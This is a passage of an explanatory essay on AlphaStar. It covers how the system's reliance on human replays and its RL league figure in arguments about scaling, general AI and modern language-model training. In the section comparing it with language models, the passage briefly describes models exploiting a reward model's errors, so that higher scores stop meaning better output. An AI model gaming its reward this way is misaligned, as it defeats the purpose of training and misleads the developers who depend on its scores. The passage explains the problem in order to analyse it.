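|---|---|---|---|---|---|
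| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 971,000 | Choice of what z contains | 384 TPUs for 44 days | Grandmaster |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | None | Rules of the game, for search | 5,000 TPUs generating games, for hours (chess) or days (Go) | Beat the strongest programs |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 with 17 heroes | None | Shaped rewards, scripts, altered training games | Ten months, about 7 × 10^22 operations | Beat the world champions |
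| Ataraxos | Stratego | None | Rules of the game, for search | Under $8,000 | Beat a four-time world champion |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | None | No shaped rewards | 4 graphics processors for 7 days | Beat the two strongest players |

These results refute any general claim that RL needs human games to master long games, hidden information or real-time strategy. They don't show how much AlphaStar needed human games, because the game, the interface and the budget all change from row to row. Comparing budgets can be misleading. The Generals.io agent used 28 chip-days and AlphaStar at least 16,896, but Straka and colleagues had a simulator that runs at more than 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor, while AlphaStar's games occupied tens of thousands of CPU cores. Moves in Generals.io are also much simpler. An army steps to a neighbouring square on a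 grid, and the agent never has to build something like an air force before it can learn to use it.

A strong agent trained from scratch in StarCraft itself would be much better evidence. *Pluto*, which plays StarCraft II's predecessor, StarCraft: Brood War, may turn out to be one. According to its documentation, a single network trained by self-play RL plays the whole game with all three races and without scripted play. The network makes a decision every six frames, or about four times a second at normal speed.

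Pluto's developers have released it as a beta for testing. Its documentation contains no rating, tournament result or figure for training compute, and no information on whether the network started from random weights or from human replays. "Trained by self-play" could describe either. The program chooses its opening from a list of named builds, favouring those that have worked against the same opponent before. If people wrote that list, they supplied some of the strategic knowledge that AlphaStar took from replays through z.

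## How AlphaStar is used in arguments about AI progress

People began drawing general conclusions from AlphaStar within weeks of its first public matches in January 2019. Some took it as proof that scaling works, while others concluded that such systems depend on human data. Critics called it an advance in reinforcement learning that brought general AI no closer. More recently, people have cited it as an early example of the way companies train language models. Each argument relies on a different part of AlphaStar's training, and some of the conclusions are stronger than that part can support.

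### Scale

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, had not expected imitation to work at all in a game as long as StarCraft II. A policy that copies people makes small mistakes, which lead to situations that people rarely reach. It has few training examples of those situations, so it makes larger mistakes and goes further off course. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) cites the standard worst case, in which an expected error of ε per step can lead to a total error proportional to T²ε over T steps. In that case, a game ten times as long can have a hundred times the total error. Go lasts at most about 250 moves and StarCraft II involves thousands of decisions, yet DeepMind's first imitation agent played at the level of a human in Gold, the third-lowest of seven leagues.

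Irpan guessed that the replays also showed how to recover from mistakes, because they came from players of such varied skill. Mathieu and colleagues later found that training only on the best players' games made an agent worse. That fits his guess, but the agent may also have been worse because it had far fewer games to learn from.

He also argued that large RL projects tend either to fail completely or to become very good once they have enough compute. Early on, an agent learns too slowly for progress to be visible. Better methods multiply its learning speed until progress is visible, and after that it mostly needs more games. DeepMind took almost three years to produce an agent that could beat TLO, but needed only seven more days of training to produce agents that beat MaNa. Nobody knows whether the earlier agents would also have beaten MaNa, so the example doesn't show how much the extra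 week helped.

Irpan's predictions for the following year had mixed results. He correctly predicted that the same methods would work for other races and maps, but he also expected DeepMind to keep using a different agent in each game, and the later system had one network per race. His boldest prediction was that AlphaStar would beat any professional in any match-up over five games if the only new restriction was a camera. He thought this was more than 50% likely even if AlphaStar was also capped at 700 actions per minute in short bursts.

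DeepMind never ran that test, and the limit it chose was much tighter. AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one at BlizzCon in November 2019. But Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, and AlphaStar lost the only game it played as Terran.

None of this establishes a scaling trend. To establish one, researchers train the same system at several sizes, keep everything else fixed, and measure how performance changes. DeepMind published one full-scale run, and Irpan himself lists about a dozen techniques that went into the system, many of them only a year old at the time. The combination of techniques could have contributed as much to the result as the amount of compute.

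The closest thing to a trend is AlphaStar's rise on the public ladder between day 27 and day 44 of the training run. That comparison is shaky because Vinyals and colleagues ended the games of AlphaStar Mid, the day-27 version, while its rating was still rising. They did so because its account was no longer anonymous.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo extrapolates much further. He imagines that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what researchers could have built with the ideas of 2020. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) If the answer includes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, then compute is the main thing missing. Compute keeps growing, so such AI may be close.

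One of his answers is OmegaStar, an AlphaStar with a network ten million times as large, about the size of a human brain. His budget for it is 10^35 operations:

- Reaching AlphaStar's level at StarCraft II would take at most 10^30 operations, ten million times the 10^23 or so that AlphaStar used.
- Giving OmegaStar as much practice at each of the 30,000 games sold on Steam, an online games shop, would take about 10^34.
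- The remainder would go on predicting text, images and video, and on conversations with billions of people.

Kokotajlo infers OmegaStar's abilities from trends in language models, where larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance, rather than from AlphaStar's results. He later put the chance that those trends would level off within the next million-fold increase at perhaps 20%, and thought OmegaStar would probably fail in that case too.

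Another reason for doubt is that AlphaStar needs replays to start from and opponents to train against, while many Steam games are single-player and few have a large public archive of replays. Language models have since improved enormously with more compute, which supports Kokotajlo's view that further scaling would bring large gains. But those models started by predicting text, which he adds to OmegaStar only after the games, so their progress is weak evidence about what a larger AlphaStar league would do.

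### Dependence on human data

AlphaStar's strategies came largely from human play, but it also departed from human habits. *Take That, Humans!*, a 2019 article in the AI newsletter The Batch, therefore goes too far when it says that AlphaStar "doesn't invent its own strategies" but adopts human ones and hones them. The KL penalty allowed any departure from human play that won enough games. The January agents, for instance, built more workers than professionals think worthwhile, apparently as insurance against raids. Professionals discussed the idea at length but mostly didn't adopt it, so AlphaStar's departures from human play were not necessarily improvements.

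People also cite the Nature paper as an admission that the method only suits fields with many human demonstrations. Vinyals and colleagues say this only about imitation learning, and in the same passage they write that the RL algorithm "can be applied to any RL environment". Both statements are true, but an algorithm that can run in an environment may still learn little there. In the short ablations, the same algorithm without human games lost to a bot meant for beginners.

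The reply is that human data may only be a temporary aid to exploration. DeepMind used expert games for AlphaGo and did better without them a year later, and something similar might happen in StarCraft II once someone finds a better way to explore. No published result shows this yet, and there may be little practical reason to try. Irpan points out that researchers rarely have reason to discard a good starting policy unless doing without it is the point of the research.

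David Silver and Oriol Vinyals led the AlphaStar team together but have since diverged on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their reason, which is that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit".

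Silver then left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the plan as having "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of Silver's AlphaStar colleagues joined him in September 2026. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led AlphaStar's RL work and now runs RL at the company.

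These people know how much AlphaStar depended on replays, and they are betting that they can do without such help. The company raised $1.1 billion in April from investors including Sequoia, but the funding shows only that investors are confident. Sutton is less dismissive of human data than the plan might suggest. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

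### Causal reasoning and general AI

DeepMind (2019) expected that its methods "could be applied to many other domains", and the Nature paper mentions personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots. The pseudonymous writer orthonormal disagreed that year, calling AlphaStar a real advance in RL that lacked causal reasoning, which orthonormal considered essential for general AI. Causal reasoning here means thinking "if I did this, my opponent could do that, so I had better do something else".

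On this view, the league replaces such reasoning with a kind of evolution. Agents that play a bad strategy lose to agents that counter it, and training eliminates the strategy. This works only for strategies that some agent in the league has found. AlphaStar's Zerg agents settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents got little practice against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game. Covering as many strategies as humans explore might take more compute than even DeepMind could supply.

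Orthonormal's best example was building placement, where each decision matters little but the overall layout matters a lot. In one game, AlphaStar walled in its own new units with factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, so it could have freed the units by moving one. Instead, it destroyed a factory and began rebuilding it before the units could get out.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, so training could eventually produce it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero's network, which plays Go at a professional level without looking ahead, even in positions that never came up in training. It is hard to say how that differs from reasoning. One objection was that the network had learned from a search that did look ahead. Christiano thought the search had sped up learning, perhaps tenfold,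 without changing what the network could learn.

He agreed that finding such reasoning by RL alone would take a very long time. He thought the important questions were whether a network could learn by copying people instead, and how large it would have to be to compete with a human. He guessed that it would need a trillion to a quadrillion weights.

Companies have since trained much larger networks on human text and then by RL. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the answers had to be full proofs. Finding a long proof requires working out what follows from each assumption and giving up on approaches that fail, which is hard to describe as copying or as a fixed set of habits that happened to win.

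Mathematics has no opponent and no buildings to misplace, so it tests orthonormal's complaint only in part.

Christiano's general claim that training can produce reasoning of this kind has held up well. Orthonormal's narrower claim, that AlphaStar's own methods would not produce it at an affordable cost, remains untested because the systems that succeeded are so different from AlphaStar. For example, DeepSeek's language model R1 has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many as AlphaStar. Its training text is full of people explaining causes, plans and mistakes, whereas a replay contains only the moves. R1 can also write pages of reasoning before it answers, while AlphaStar acted about three times a second and had no comparable way to reason through a decision.

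### The comparison with language models

Vinyals, who went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's family of language models, made the best-known comparison of language models' training with AlphaStar's. He was speaking to Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's podcast episode of 12 December, *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024). According to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024), he said that the two basic steps of training have hardly changed from AlphaGo through AlphaStar to language models. The model first imitates a large body of human data, and then RL adjusts it towards results that earn a reward. He added that important details differ.

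| | AlphaStar | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the model imitates first | Games by the top 22% of StarCraft II players | Text on almost every subject |
| Where most of the compute goes | RL | Imitation, as of Vinyals's 2024 interview |
| Main reward in RL | Winning | Human preferences, or answers that a program can check |
| Main purpose of the KL penalty | Keeping human strategies in use | Keeping the text sensible and limiting abuse of the reward |
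| Opponents | A league that keeps adapting | Usually none |

AlphaStar's training most closely resembles a language model's in the imitation step, where both learn to predict what a person did next, whether that was a click or a word. But AlphaStar learned only about StarCraft II from its replays, while a language model picks up some knowledge of law, cookery and programming from its broader data. Vinyals was still stressing the importance of breadth in June 2026, when he said that training at scale on mixed data kept producing new abilities.

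RL took up most of AlphaStar's training. Irpan noted that the January system spent about three days on imitation, followed by 14 days in the league. Vinyals explained that the RL stage for language models was often relatively short because the rewards were not clean. A game program records who won, but people can't agree on which of two poems is better. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's preferences and use its scores. The reward model might be right 80% of the time, and the language model learns to exploit its errors, so a higher score no longer means a better poem. AlphaStar's main reward could not go wrong in this way because it was for winning, which was exactly what DeepMind wanted.

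This is also why the KL penalty has a somewhat different purpose in the two cases. In both, training aims to maximise:

expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the reference policy is usually the model as it stood before RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early language model trained on human preferences, used such a penalty to stop the model from drifting into text that the reward model overrated. AlphaStar needed it mainly so that the agent kept trying strategies it would otherwise have abandoned too soon.

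The league has no real counterpart in ordinary language-model training. AlphaStar's opponents improved along with it, so its task kept getting harder without anyone writing new exercises. A language model usually works through a set of questions, and once it answers a question correctly every time, it learns nothing more from it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek brought the two kinds of training closer together with R1-Zero. It rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check, so there was no reward model to exploit. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. A weak KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference policy, which DeepSeek replaced with the current model every 400 steps. TStarBot-X's designers had used a similar idea in StarCraft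 II, keeping their agent close to its own recent versions instead of to the imitation agent. During RL, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including a great deal of mathematics and code. Because of this training, it could already solve about one competition problem in six, so RL had successes to build on from the start. People often describe R1-Zero as having learned to reason without human examples, because DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate between this training and RL. But it corresponds to the AlphaStar agent that began RL from imitation-trained weights, not to the one that never saw a human game.

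R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It started with a few thousand readable worked examples, then used RL, then trained the model to imitate about 800,000 selected examples, many generated by an earlier version of the model, and finished with more RL. "Imitation first, then RL" is an incomplete description of R1's training, as it is of AlphaStar's. The counterpart to DeepMind's ablation without human games would be a model that starts from random weights and never trains on human text, which is much closer to what Sequoia Capital says Silver's company is attempting.
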